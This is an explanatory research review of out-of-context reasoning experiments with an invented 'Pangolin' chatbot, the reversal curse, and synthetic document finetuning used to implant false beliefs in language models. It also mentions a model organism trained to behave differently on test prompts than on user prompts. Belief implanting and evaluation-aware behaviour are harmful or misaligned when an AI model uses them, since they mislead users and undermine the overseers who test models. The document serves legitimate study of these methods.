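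An experimenter might train one model on 300 paraphrases of the Pangolin chatbot's description and 300 copies of Aardvark's, then compare the two. If the biography result carries over, Pangolin's paraphrases would also help the model store Aardvark's description, so the comparison would underestimate the value of paraphrasing. Training a separate model for each condition avoids this problem.

Questions and answers can partly replace varied text if the model sees them early enough in training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though it had seen only one biography of each person. In the chatbot experiments, demonstrations did not help a model trained on copies. This might be because those demonstrations covered three chatbots rather than 50,000 people.

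The percentages would probably differ for a finetuned model. These models were tiny and had been trained only on biographies, each repeated hundreds of times. GPT-3 had already been trained on varied text about millions of real people and products, so it may have tended to store facts under names even before finetuning. A one-sentence chatbot description also contains no earlier facts that the model could link a new fact to, only earlier words.

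### Putting the name before or after the task

Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences, but every biography still began with the person's name. Moving the name has a different effect from shuffling sentences. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A".

"The Reversal Curse" used invented celebrities, each with a unique description, divided into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, the description always came first. The third group's facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such statements can be reversed. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order used for its group, making 3,600 documents in total. The paraphrases changed the wording but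 kept the order of name and description.

The test used prompts with wordings that the model had not seen in training. GPT-3-175B gave these results:

| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(Part of the gap between 50.0% and 96.7% arises because an exact match is easier to achieve for a short name than for a long description.)

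The reverse failure also appeared in the model's probabilities. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Statistical tests showed no difference across four model sizes, with three training runs each. More paraphrases did not help either. With 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, 40,000 documents in all, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on descriptions followed by names and 0.0% in both reverse directions.

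The next-word loss may explain this. Training on a name followed by a description adjusts the probability of the description given the name, but the loss has no term for the probability of the name given the description, so training doesn't directly improve it. When a statement was in the prompt, the models could reverse it with accuracy at or near 100%, so the failure lies in how they store the fact during training.

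Another experiment in the same paper used instructions, which makes it closer to the chatbot setting. One training set contained instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]". Another contained the same pairs as "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both sets also included worked examples for 1,000 of the 1,100 pairs. Llama-1 models then had to answer the remaining 100 questions. They scored above 80% when the instructions put the question before the answer. When the answer came first, they scored below 7%, which Berglund and colleagues attributed to chance.

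A test prompt that names Pangolin and expects German requires the model to infer the task from the name. "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" trains the model to do this, but "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", one of the 2023 paraphrases, trains it to predict the name from the task. If the reversal result applies to chatbots, task-first paraphrases contribute little to a test that starts from the name. An experimenter with 300 paraphrases, half of them task-first, may effectively have 150. A model trained only on task-first sentences would probably fail the test altogether, and the failure could easily be mistaken for an inability to reason out of context.

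Task-first sentences do matter when the model must go from behaviour to name, because they train that direction directly. Imran and colleagues ran such a test when they showed GPT-4o replies in German and asked for its name. An experimenter who wants to use both tests should include both orders and record how many sentences have each. Longer texts need more careful counting, because one document can mention the task both before and after the name and so train both directions.

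Mixing the orders might also help a name-first test indirectly, by keeping the name from always appearing in the same position. In the chatbot paper, Berglund and colleagues recommended data augmentation that shuffles the order of items, and likened it to flipping images when training an image classifier. Evans similarly suspected that models need more than one order. Neither the chatbot experiments nor the celebrity experiments tested whether task-first text improves name-first performance. The third group of celebrities gives little reason to expect that it would, since seeing 30 facts in both orders did not help with the other facts.

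The order of name and task probably doesn't explain why training on repeated copies failed in 2023. The published examples of the chatbot descriptions put the name first, which is the order the test needed. If the repeated sentences did too, GPT-3 failed despite hundreds of exposures in that order.

Researchers have also reduced the reversal problem by changing the training procedure. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same total compute, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only forwards. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps using the text on both sides. On one task with names and descriptions, GLM reached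 about 80% accuracy and Llama 0%. A modified finetuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

These results support the loss-based explanation, because changing what the model has to predict changes which direction it learns. They are less useful for studying what ordinary finetuning on a description can do, because they come from methods that replace it. Writing some of the sentences in the other order is a simpler way to study that question.

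### Changing the genre

Rewriting a sentence as a poem or a report changes more than its wording. *Exploring out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) fine-tuning in LLMs* credits Miles Turpin with trying this on the chatbots in follow-up experiments, which appeared in autumn 2023, soon after the original paper. GPT-4's creative rewritings helped mainly with calling codes and, to a lesser extent, German.

Turpin added these rewritings to the existing paraphrases, so both the number and the variety of descriptions increased. Adding more ordinary paraphrases hadn't helped, so variety is the more likely cause of the gain. But Turpin could not tell which rewritings were responsible. A few texts that happened to resemble the calling-code prompt could have produced most of the gain, which would explain why it was so uneven.

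More variety can hurt. When Turpin also varied the prompt formats in the training data, the score fell from 40% to 32%. *Exploring out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) fine-tuning in LLMs* describes a similar limit in a different setting. Its author had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 417 documents, in 74 genres, about how developers test and deploy language models. Finetuning on them helped GPT-4o act differently on test prompts than on ordinary user prompts, but beyond about 400 documents the gains shrank and then results got worse. The author suspected that more documents might have helped under other training settings. The experiment didn't include a comparison with plain paraphrases, so we can't tell what the genres contributed.

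*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* makes that comparison. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to rewrite each source document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. They kept the total number of tokens about each document equal across conditions, so a model trained on the rewrites was trained on the original fewer times. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 at a batch size of 1,024.

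| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, nine paraphrases and new genres | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases added almost nothing to plain repetition, as expected, because batches this large already limit overfitting. The new genres still helped, especially with conclusions, so they must do something besides stopping the model from memorising exact prefixes. They also didn't help by repeating the tested phrases more often, since the correct answers appeared less frequently in them than in the original or the paraphrases.

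However, training only on the new genres did worse than repeating the original when the test required the model to complete a sentence with the exact phrase from the source. The 1-billion-weight model gained little from the new genres in any form. The advantage over paraphrases did not depend on which model wrote the texts. Eleven generator set-ups led to accuracies between 38.5% and 40.5% on stated facts, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases, and larger generators were no better. Experimenters therefore have little reason to pay for the strongest available model to write training text.

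A strong or weak generator can cause another problem. Textbooks and question-and-answer pages explain what follows from a statement, so some of the gain on conclusions may come from text that already states them. The researchers checked for the exact answer phrases, but a conclusion can appear in other words. Such text is welcome when the aim is to teach a model a document, but it can invalidate the result of an out-of-context reasoning test. For example, a "product review" of Pangolin might mention that a customer asked about the weather in English and got a reply in German. The review describes the test case and its answer, but checking only for demonstrations would miss it because it contains no German and no demonstration in the strict sense.

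### Training files that separate the causes

An experimenter who only needs a model that answers as Pangolin can combine all these methods. To explain why the model succeeds, the experimenter needs separate training files. In the following set, each file contains 300 documents about Pangolin, and the test prompt starts from the name.

| 300 documents about Pangolin | What the file tests |
|---|---|
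| One name-first sentence, copied | The baseline |
| The same copies, with 15–30% of input tokens masked | Whether avoiding identical prefixes is enough |
| Name-first paraphrases | Whether new wording adds anything to noise |
| Task-first paraphrases | Whether the Reversal Curse applies to acting on a description |
| Half name-first and half task-first paraphrases | Whether mixed order helps or only halves the useful text |
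| Name-first texts in several genres, with the same total number of tokens | Whether genre adds anything to new wording |

Training on the masked file requires some control over the training code, because the method works by giving the model damaged input and training it to predict the undamaged words. If the experimenter puts damaged sentences into an ordinary training file, the model also learns to predict the damage. The experimenter can therefore run this condition on an open model, but not through a finetuning service that accepts only finished text.

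The documents in the genre file are longer than single sentences, so keeping both the number of documents and the number of tokens equal means making the paraphrases longer too, for example by asking for each one to be a short paragraph. Otherwise the genre file contains more mentions of Pangolin and German, and a higher score could come from the extra mentions.

With three training runs per file, the full set takes 18 finetuning runs. If that is too many, the first three files are the most informative to start with. A large gain from masking would suggest that GPT-3's failure on copies was mainly a training problem. If masking improved recall but the model still answered in English, while paraphrases led it to answer in German, then paraphrases would be helping the model act on what it learned in a way that the question-answering studies could not detect.

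## From paraphrased sentences to synthetic documents

Safety researchers who want a model to absorb an invented fact now commonly train it on whole documents rather than on reworded sentences. One language model writes thousands of articles, reports and forum posts that treat the fact as true, and the researchers finetune another model on them as if they were ordinary web pages. This method, called synthetic document finetuning, varies genre much more than Turpin did by adding poems and reports to the chatbot descriptions. Models trained this way can often use the fact as well as repeat it. But a document of several hundred words also contains a lot of other information, which may include the answer to the test.

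### Writing thousands of documents about Pangolin

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described a procedure that several later studies adapted. They used it to make models accept false claims about the real world, but it would also suit an invented chatbot. For Pangolin, it would go like this:

1. The experimenter writes a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. It might explain that the company Latent released a chatbot that answers in German whatever language the user writes in, why Latent designed it that way, and who uses it.
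2. The experimenter condenses this context into key facts, such as "Pangolin answers every question in German".
3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it online, such as product reviews, newspaper articles and support threads.
4. The language model expands each type into specific ideas. One support thread might come from a hotel manager who wants Pangolin to reply in English.
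5. It writes several documents for each idea, with the whole universe context in its prompt.
6. It criticises and rewrites each document, removing placeholders such as "[Name here]" and anything that contradicts the context.

Wang and colleagues usually trained for one epoch on 40,000 documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used such documents to make a model add a marker to its outputs. It specified 75 document types per key fact, 40 ideas per type and one to ten documents per idea. That makes 3,000 ideas per key fact and, if every number from one to ten was equally likely, about 16,500 documents.

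Revision (step 6) helps less than Wang and colleagues first reported. They originally wrote that it drastically increased a model's belief in the claim. Two months later they added a correction saying that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not seen the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, the benefit of revision was more modest.

A generator can also repeat itself on a large scale. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in documents they produced at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They fixed this by listing names and phrases for the generator to avoid and by putting random names into its prompts. A name that common could become a surface cue for the implanted fact, so it is worth counting the most frequent names and phrases before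 training.

### Testing what a model does with a claim

Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. They tested for belief with two kinds of multiple-choice question, an open-ended question, and a harder test in which the model sees both the false account and the true one and must choose the more likely. The finetuned models accepted many false claims but not the most implausible ones.

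The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve a physics problem. But when a prompt presented the true and false accounts side by side, the model identified the inverse cube law as false. A model can therefore act on a claim in one prompt and reject it in another, which is a good reason to use several kinds of prompt.

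Wang and colleagues also translated their tests from English into several other languages, and the results stayed roughly the same. This counts against the simplest kind of lexical matching, since a model that had only associated certain English words should have done worse. It doesn't rule out word association, because names and numbers often stay the same in translation.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 false claims more thoroughly. They usually implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from events set after the model's training data ends, which that data doesn't contradict, to egregious falsehoods such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

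One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test whether the model would use this claim, the researchers asked it for smart-oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Finetuned models often relied on the false claims, except for the egregious ones, but so did ordinary models when their prompt included a persuasive statement of the claim.

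The researchers put pressure on both groups by telling the models that they had just learned something false, asking them to criticise text containing the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often abandoned it, while finetuned models mostly kept it unless it was egregious. More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, changed its position during its chain of thought in at most 10% of cases.

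Slocum and colleagues then examined the models' internal states with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ends and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

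Pangolin is an invented product, so claims about it contradict nothing the model knows and should be among the easier ones to implant. The probe results are less informative about aliases, because a model could represent "Pangolin answers in German" as true and still fail to recognise Pangolin under another description.

### Consistency matters more than realism

To find out which features of the documents mattered, Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite them in different ways and finetuned a model on each version.

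| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| Greater consistency with the universe context | Substantially higher |
| Clearer and more direct statements of the claim | Substantially higher |
| Greater realism | Much smaller effect |
| Famous sources, invented sources or none | No difference |
| Everyday language in place of technical terms | Somewhat lower on some tests |
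| A notice that the document is false | Lower only for egregious claims |
| Plain explanatory text in place of documents, with the same number of tokens | Lower |

The first two rows started from poor drafts that had contradictions, vague statements and placeholders, so the gains would probably be smaller for a corpus that was already sound. An experimenter with a limited budget should still check that no document has Pangolin replying in English before working on convincing letterheads.

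The result on sources does not necessarily conflict with the 2023 experiment in which GPT-3 learned to favour the more reliable of two news outlets. Those outlets contradicted each other, whereas here every document supports the same claim, so training puts little pressure on the model to distinguish between sources.

The notices stated that the text was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. When asked, models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims. As in the Andoria experiment, the models learned what the text was about more readily than whether it was true. The comparison is loose because these documents contain only one notice alongside hundreds of words asserting the claim.

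### What documents add to paraphrases

Slocum and colleagues compared documents with paraphrases directly. They kept the training set at 40,000 texts and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the texts were paraphrases of the universe context. More variety made little difference on direct questions about the claim, but it helped substantially on tests that required the model to apply the claim elsewhere.

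This fits an earlier result from Wang and colleagues, who trained some models on a million tokens of reworded universe contexts and others on a million tokens of revised documents. Both groups of models did about equally well on the test that shows both accounts, though that test is still a direct question about the claim.

Documents contain at least three things that a paraphrase such as "Pangolin's replies are always in German" lacks. They describe consequences (a hotel that installs Pangolin may need a translator for its guests) and uses (a language teacher sets conversations with Pangolin as homework). They also refer to the chatbot in other ways, such as "Latent's assistant" or "the app my daughter uses for school".

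This may help because of the next-word loss. In a short paraphrase, knowing Pangolin's habit mainly helps the model predict the word "German". In a story about a hotel porter who can't read Pangolin's replies and phones a colleague in Munich, it also helps the model predict "can't read" and "Munich". Training then rewards the model for using the fact in places where the text doesn't state it. No one has isolated this effect, but current recipes deliberately produce such text. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) had their generator state each claim, assume it as background, mention it in passing, or elaborate on it. These four approaches, 18 document types, six styles and three lengths give 1,296 combinations.

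Training on synthetic documents doesn't guarantee that a model will use what it has learned. Højmark and Scheurer found that models could often recall an implanted fact when asked but didn't use it while working on a task, much as the GPT-3 models could state a chatbot's job without doing it. Their remedies included removing ordinary web pages from the training mix and a special tag from the start of each document, both of which Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models from bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Someone testing Pangolin faces the same trade-off, because a model that mentions German everywhere will also pass the test when the prompt names Pangolin.

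### How many documents a claim needs

Models typically began to believe the claims tested by Slocum and colleagues after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. More documents mainly helped with egregious claims and harder tests. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so a full set of 40,000 contained about 20 million. Generating the full set cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

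When the researchers held the number of training steps constant, they could use far fewer unique documents for plausible claims without weakening the model's belief. But for an implausible claim about code comments that human reviewers always ignore, cutting the unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents per claim for ordinary synthetic document finetuning. To avoid training a new model for every claim, they also tried a prompt-conditioned method, which trains a single model on documents about many claims. Each training document follows a tag containing the claim it supports, and at test time the experimenter puts a new claim in the tag. This method used only 200 to 500 documents per claim.

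Before training, Qwen3-8B followed a new claim without citing the tag in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This share rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Adding more documents about each claim raised this share much less. In a separate run with 40 claims, the corresponding share was 21% with one document per claim, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

These beliefs were less robust. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then insisted that authoritative references contradicted the claim. The model passed only if it asserted the claim at the start and again after both challenges. Models finetuned on a single claim passed more often than the prompt-conditioned model, even after further training that rewarded the prompt-conditioned model for following claims without mentioning the tag. The finetuned models also did better on questions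 that took the true fact for granted.

The smaller document count therefore doesn't show how many documents Pangolin needs. The prompt-conditioned model has the tested claim in its prompt, so it doesn't have to retrieve the claim from training, and its success is not out-of-context reasoning. The documents teach it to treat whatever the tag contains as fact.

### Whether newer models need fewer wordings

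No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether larger or newer models need fewer wordings of a fact. The closest evidence comes from training different models on the same documents. Slocum and colleagues did this for six false claims, using models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and found that the larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1, which they had to train on synthetic conversations instead of documents, also showed strong belief. They suggest that larger models generalise better from small amounts of finetuning data. Wang and colleagues found that belief in egregious claims stayed roughly constant from Claude 3 Haiku to the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

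Neither comparison varied both the model and the number of wordings. If a large model and a small one both do well on 40,000 documents, the large one might have needed only 400, or as many as the small one. The 2023 finding that larger GPT-3 models needed less data suggests that larger models need fewer wordings, but it concerns the total amount of data, and those models are now very old.

Some studies of single models found that a few versions were enough. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), a Llama model's accuracy on questions about companies levelled off at around three paraphrases per fact. Højmark and Scheurer, using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, kept the total number of training tokens fixed and often got the best results from three passes over a third as many documents. However, *Knowledge-Instruct* tested question answering rather than acting on a description, and Højmark and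 Scheurer still used thousands of documents.

Adding text also has limits. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) scaled several existing recipes up to 700 million tokens with a Llama model of 8 billion weights and found that they plateaued. Synthetic questions and answers taught the model the contents of a set of long texts more efficiently than synthetic documents did. For Pangolin, synthetic questions could easily include the test itself.

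Højmark and Scheurer suspect that failing to apply facts in unfamiliar settings is mostly a problem for smaller models, because larger ones represent concepts in ways that depend less on wording. Sutradhar and Roger, who worked with models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, worry that greater capability could hurt when the claims are false, because a more capable model may more easily detect that a claim conflicts with what it has learned. An invented chatbot such as Pangolin avoids that conflict, so it would suit an experiment that is still missing. An experimenter could train several sizes of one model family on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 wordings of Pangolin's description, keep total exposures constant, and see where each model's score levels off.

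### When an inference becomes recall

Like textbook-style rewrites, synthetic documents may already state the conclusions that a test asks the model to infer. Slocum and colleagues argue that diverse documents force a model to integrate a claim with the rest of its knowledge. But they deliberately included possible implications in their universe contexts, and a generator that writes 40,000 documents about hotter ovens may well cover kitchen safety or equipment wear in some of them. If the trained model then gives a higher maintenance budget, it may have inferred the increase from the claim about ovens or learned it from a document that said something similar.

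Højmark and Scheurer give an example of how the inference can disappear. Documents saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites a TypeScript program. It works better to train on documents saying that such rewrites need try-catch blocks (code that handles errors) to comply with European rules, because these supply the step that the model would otherwise have had to take. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports consistent gains from a similar technique, in which researchers give a model the training documents in its prompt, have it write out what follows from them, and add the results to the training data.

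Even rare errors add up in a large corpus. If one document in a thousand shows Pangolin answering an English question in German, a set of 40,000 contains 40 such demonstrations, close to the 50 that Berglund and colleagues wrote for each auxiliary chatbot. They could check their 300 short descriptions per chatbot by hand, but nobody is likely to read the 20 million tokens in the larger set to find these errors.

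The experimenter should therefore write the test questions before the documents and tell the generator which situations and consequences to leave out. Another language model can then read every document and flag any that shows the tested behaviour or answers a test question. Højmark and Scheurer recommend such automatic grading to catch unwanted implications about how the model should behave. The experimenter can estimate how much the grader misses by adding a few documents known to contain the behaviour and counting how many of them the grader flags.

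Removing every consequence would turn the documents back into long paraphrases and probably lose much of their benefit. It is better to remove only the consequences being tested. For example, the corpus could describe Pangolin in hotels and schools, and the model could then be tested on whether Pangolin would suit an emergency helpline in Texas, as long as no document discusses helplines or anything close to them.

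## Checking which words the training text and the test share

Leaving the tested consequences out of the training documents keeps a model from seeing the answers during training, but it doesn't prevent lexical matching. A corpus that never mentions a helpline can still put "Pangolin" near "German" in every document, and then the name in the test prompt is enough to elicit German. An experimenter can measure this word overlap before training by comparing the training text with the test prompts and the replies that would count as correct.

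### The name and the task in every sentence

The 2023 paraphrases share words with the test prompt by design. Berglund and colleagues' filter required phrases such as "German" and "AI assistant", but they don't state whether it also required the chatbot's name, Pangolin. This matters little for a test that starts from the name, since only sentences that contain both the name and the task can help the model. Anyone who reuses the data can count the paraphrases that include the name. A reply to the team's forum post, *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, links to a file of paraphrases for the German task in the released code.

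A useful count is the lift of each word in the test prompt. For a word *w*,

$$\text{lift}(w)=\frac{\text{share of documents with }w\text{ that also contain "German"}}{\text{share of all documents that contain "German"}}$$

A lift of 1 means the word doesn't help predict the task. Suppose each of the 3,000 descriptions in the 2023 data includes its chatbot's name, and only the 300 about Pangolin mention German. The lift of "Pangolin" is then 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, the highest value possible in that file. A phrase spread evenly over all ten chatbots, such as "AI assistant", has a lift of 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1.

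Three hundred copies of one sentence would give "Pangolin" the same lift of 10 as the paraphrases do, because paraphrasing changes only the words around "Pangolin" and "German". Varying those words makes the name the best predictor of "German", so paraphrasing should help both a model that learns only word association and one that learns a fact about a chatbot. Word association is a realistic possibility even for well-known facts. Zhang and colleagues cite *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023), among others, for the finding that models often answer with the word that appears most frequently alongside the subject, such as Toronto for the capital of Canada.

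Lift is more informative than a list of shared words. Berglund and colleagues write that in their alias test the task description and the prompt share no keywords. But one of their alias prompts begins "The AI assistant with a 64k context window", and "AI assistant" was one of the phrases their filter required. This overlap is harmless if the descriptions of all ten chatbots use the phrase. If only Pangolin's descriptions used it, the phrase would reveal that the prompt refers to Pangolin.

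For an alias test, the experimenter should also count the training documents that contain both the alias and the task. The count should be zero, because *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models can combine two new facts without written reasoning when both appeared in the same document.

Averages over the whole file can hide a few sentences that closely resemble the test. A reply in the forum discussion included a tentative guess that repeating the best 20 or so paraphrases would work better than using all 300, though the team had not tested this. If a few sentences produce most of the effect, it makes sense to sort the paraphrases by how many words they share with the test prompt and read the top 20.

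### Which replies the model could have copied

Comparing the expected answers with the training text in the same way shows how much of a score a model could earn by reproducing strings from that text. This share varies widely by task in the 2023 results for GPT-3-175B trained on paraphrases and auxiliary demonstrations.

| Task | Score | Possible source of the words in a correct reply |
|---|---|---|
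| Fixed sentence (Quokka) | 1.0 | The descriptions, word for word |
| Antonym of an adjective (Raccoon) | 0.7 | Original training |
| Calling code of a country (Aardvark) | 0.6 | Original training |
| Positive or negative sentiment (Narwhal) | 0.1 | The descriptions, if they list the two labels |
| Name found in a text (Kakapo) | 0.1 | The test prompt |
| Reply in German (Pangolin) | 0.0 | Original training |
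| Incorrect answer (Albatross) | 0.0 | Original training, or a lucky guess |

The mean is 2.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.36, which matches the reported 37% apart from rounding. Without the fixed sentence, the one task that the largest model could pass by copying, the mean is 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25, so the model keeps most of its score. The same calculation gives mixed results for the other models.

| Model | Fixed sentence | Mean of all seven tasks | Mean of the other six |
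|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3, second largest | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3, third largest | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3, smallest | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

For the two smallest GPT-3 models, almost nothing is left. For LLaMA-1, the larger model's small advantage disappears, although a difference of 0.02 over three training runs is too small to establish that the smaller model does better.

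A commenter on the forum post argued that the small models' success with Quokka needed little more than "word association and parroting", and predicted that the models couldn't explain their answer if asked. The team replied that the third-largest GPT-3 model did better than the smallest in the replication on other tasks, which had no fixed sentence, so small models could probably do more than the simplest association. That is a fair point, but the replication used tasks chosen because a GPT-3 model already did them well. On the original seven tasks, the two smallest models show almost no sign of anything beyond copying.

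The antonym and calling-code scores are much better evidence. A correct reply depends on the input, and no description contained a worked example. The description "Aardvark gives the calling code of a country" doesn't contain any country's code, so the model had to take the number from its original training.

Finetuning must account for most of the 0.7 and 0.6 scores. The model might have guessed some tasks from the inputs alone, since a single adjective looks like the start of an antonym exercise. But without finetuning it averaged 2% over the seven tasks, so it can't have scored more than 14% on any one.

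These scores still don't show what the model learned about the trigger. It may have learned only to associate "Aardvark" with "calling code", and it could then use its general knowledge to give the number for the country in the prompt.

Single-word labels need a further precaution, because a model can get them right without using the input. If half of Narwhal's texts were positive, a model that always replied "positive" would score 0.5. Experimenters should report the best score that any constant reply could get next to the result. GPT-3 scored 0.1, well below what a constant reply could get, so it must usually have failed to give a usable label.

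### Measuring word association in invented countries

The Andoria experiment measures word association more directly. Zhang and colleagues invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal, for a total of 40 facts. They say the plain text states each fact in ten wordings, but their appendix lists nine. The facts, texts and test questions are public in the dataset *Country city animals*.

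The indirect text uses three templates. One identifies the capital by its colour among four cities. The other two are multiple-choice questions about the capital, one with the question before the options and one with it after. All three end in a colour or a letter, so the model can predict the last word only by working out which city is meant.

The comparison ratio is between the probabilities of the right city and another city, and the negation ratio is between the probabilities of "is" and "is not". On a logarithmic scale, 0 means the two probabilities are equal.

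| Model | Comparison ratio (log), plain text | Comparison ratio (log), indirect text | Negation ratio (log), plain text | Negation ratio (log), indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 13.6 | 2.1 | 0.003 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 16.9 | 6.5 | 0.0002 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.1 | 4.5 | 0.0003 | 1.6 |

If the logarithms are natural, LLaMA 3 8B trained on plain text favoured the right city by a factor of about 800,000, equally with and without "not". When trained on indirect text, it favoured the right city only eightfold, but that city was about 30 times as likely after "is" as after "is not". An experimenter who looked only at the comparison ratio would wrongly choose the plain text.

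Shared words probably exaggerate the contrast. The test phrase "The capital city of Andoria is" also begins one of the plain templates, so the models trained on plain text were trained on that exact continuation. The indirect text contains the phrase too, but always followed by a colour. A fairer measurement would use wording that appears in neither text.

The questions don't depend on that phrase. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 3 8B and the results for active forgetting, a training method that Zhang and colleagues tested on some of the tasks.

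| Question | Plain text | Indirect text | Plain text with active forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One fact, multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% | 71.3% |
| One fact in reverse, such as the country from its capital | 52.5% | 97.5% | – |
| Which of two cities' animals runs faster, and similar | 65.0% | 84.0% | – |
| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% | 51.2% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the multiple-choice questions and 50% on the questions that compare two animals, so the plain-text model was only 15 points above chance on the comparisons. Its 38.8% on combined facts is far better than picking one of 20 animals at random, which suggests that it had learned some usable facts alongside the word associations. A larger model, LLaMA 3 70B, did no better, scoring 35.0% on combined facts after plain text, but the researchers trained only a small set of weights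 added to it, so the comparison between sizes is less direct.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. To find where the models had stored what they learned, Zhang and colleagues restored the weights to their values before finetuning, one layer at a time, and recorded when accuracy fell. They started from the bottom of the stack in one run and from the top in another. In models finetuned on plain text, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third. In models finetuned on indirect text, both depended on the lowest third. The researchers conclude that models store word associations and usable facts in largely separate places.

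Active forgetting follows from that conclusion. The experimenter trains a model on plain text, resets the upper two-thirds of the layers, where most of the word associations seem to be, and trains on the same text again. Without the reset, word associations already predict the text almost perfectly, so the loss is too small to change the lower layers much. Resetting the upper layers raised accuracy on combined facts by 12.4 points. Training only the lower layers from the start raised it by less than 2, presumably because the model stored the word associations there instead.

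### Facts or practice with questions

The indirect text may have succeeded for another reason. Two of its three templates are multiple-choice questions, so it may have taught the models to use stored facts to answer questions, whatever form the facts were stored in. Zhang and colleagues did not test the templates separately. They note that a multiple-choice score is meaningless once a model has trained on such questions, so the 98.8% can't be used as evidence. They also chose the training settings by multiple-choice score, which is a poor guide for a model trained on that format.

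Active forgetting is evidence against the rival explanation, because it uses no questions in training and still improves performance on combined facts. But it raised the score by only 12.4 points, compared with 53.7 for indirect text, so more than three-quarters of the gain from indirect text could still come from practice with questions. The layer results also support the researchers' account, though less clearly. Even models that had never trained on multiple-choice questions relied on their lowest layers to answer them, but practice with questions might change the same layers.

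To determine whether indirect text teaches facts or a way of answering, an experiment would give half of the countries indirect text and the other half plain text, then ask two-fact questions about the plain half. Learning a way of answering should raise scores for every country, whereas learning facts should raise them only for the countries the indirect text describes.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) made a similar split with individuals instead of countries. Some individuals appeared in training texts that combined facts, for example by giving the birth date of someone's closest friend, and others did not. Models failed to combine facts even when they answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly. Across nine formats, the combined texts helped with new questions about the individuals who appeared in them, but never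 with questions about the others. A skill in answering questions should have helped with everyone, so this result counts against the rival explanation.

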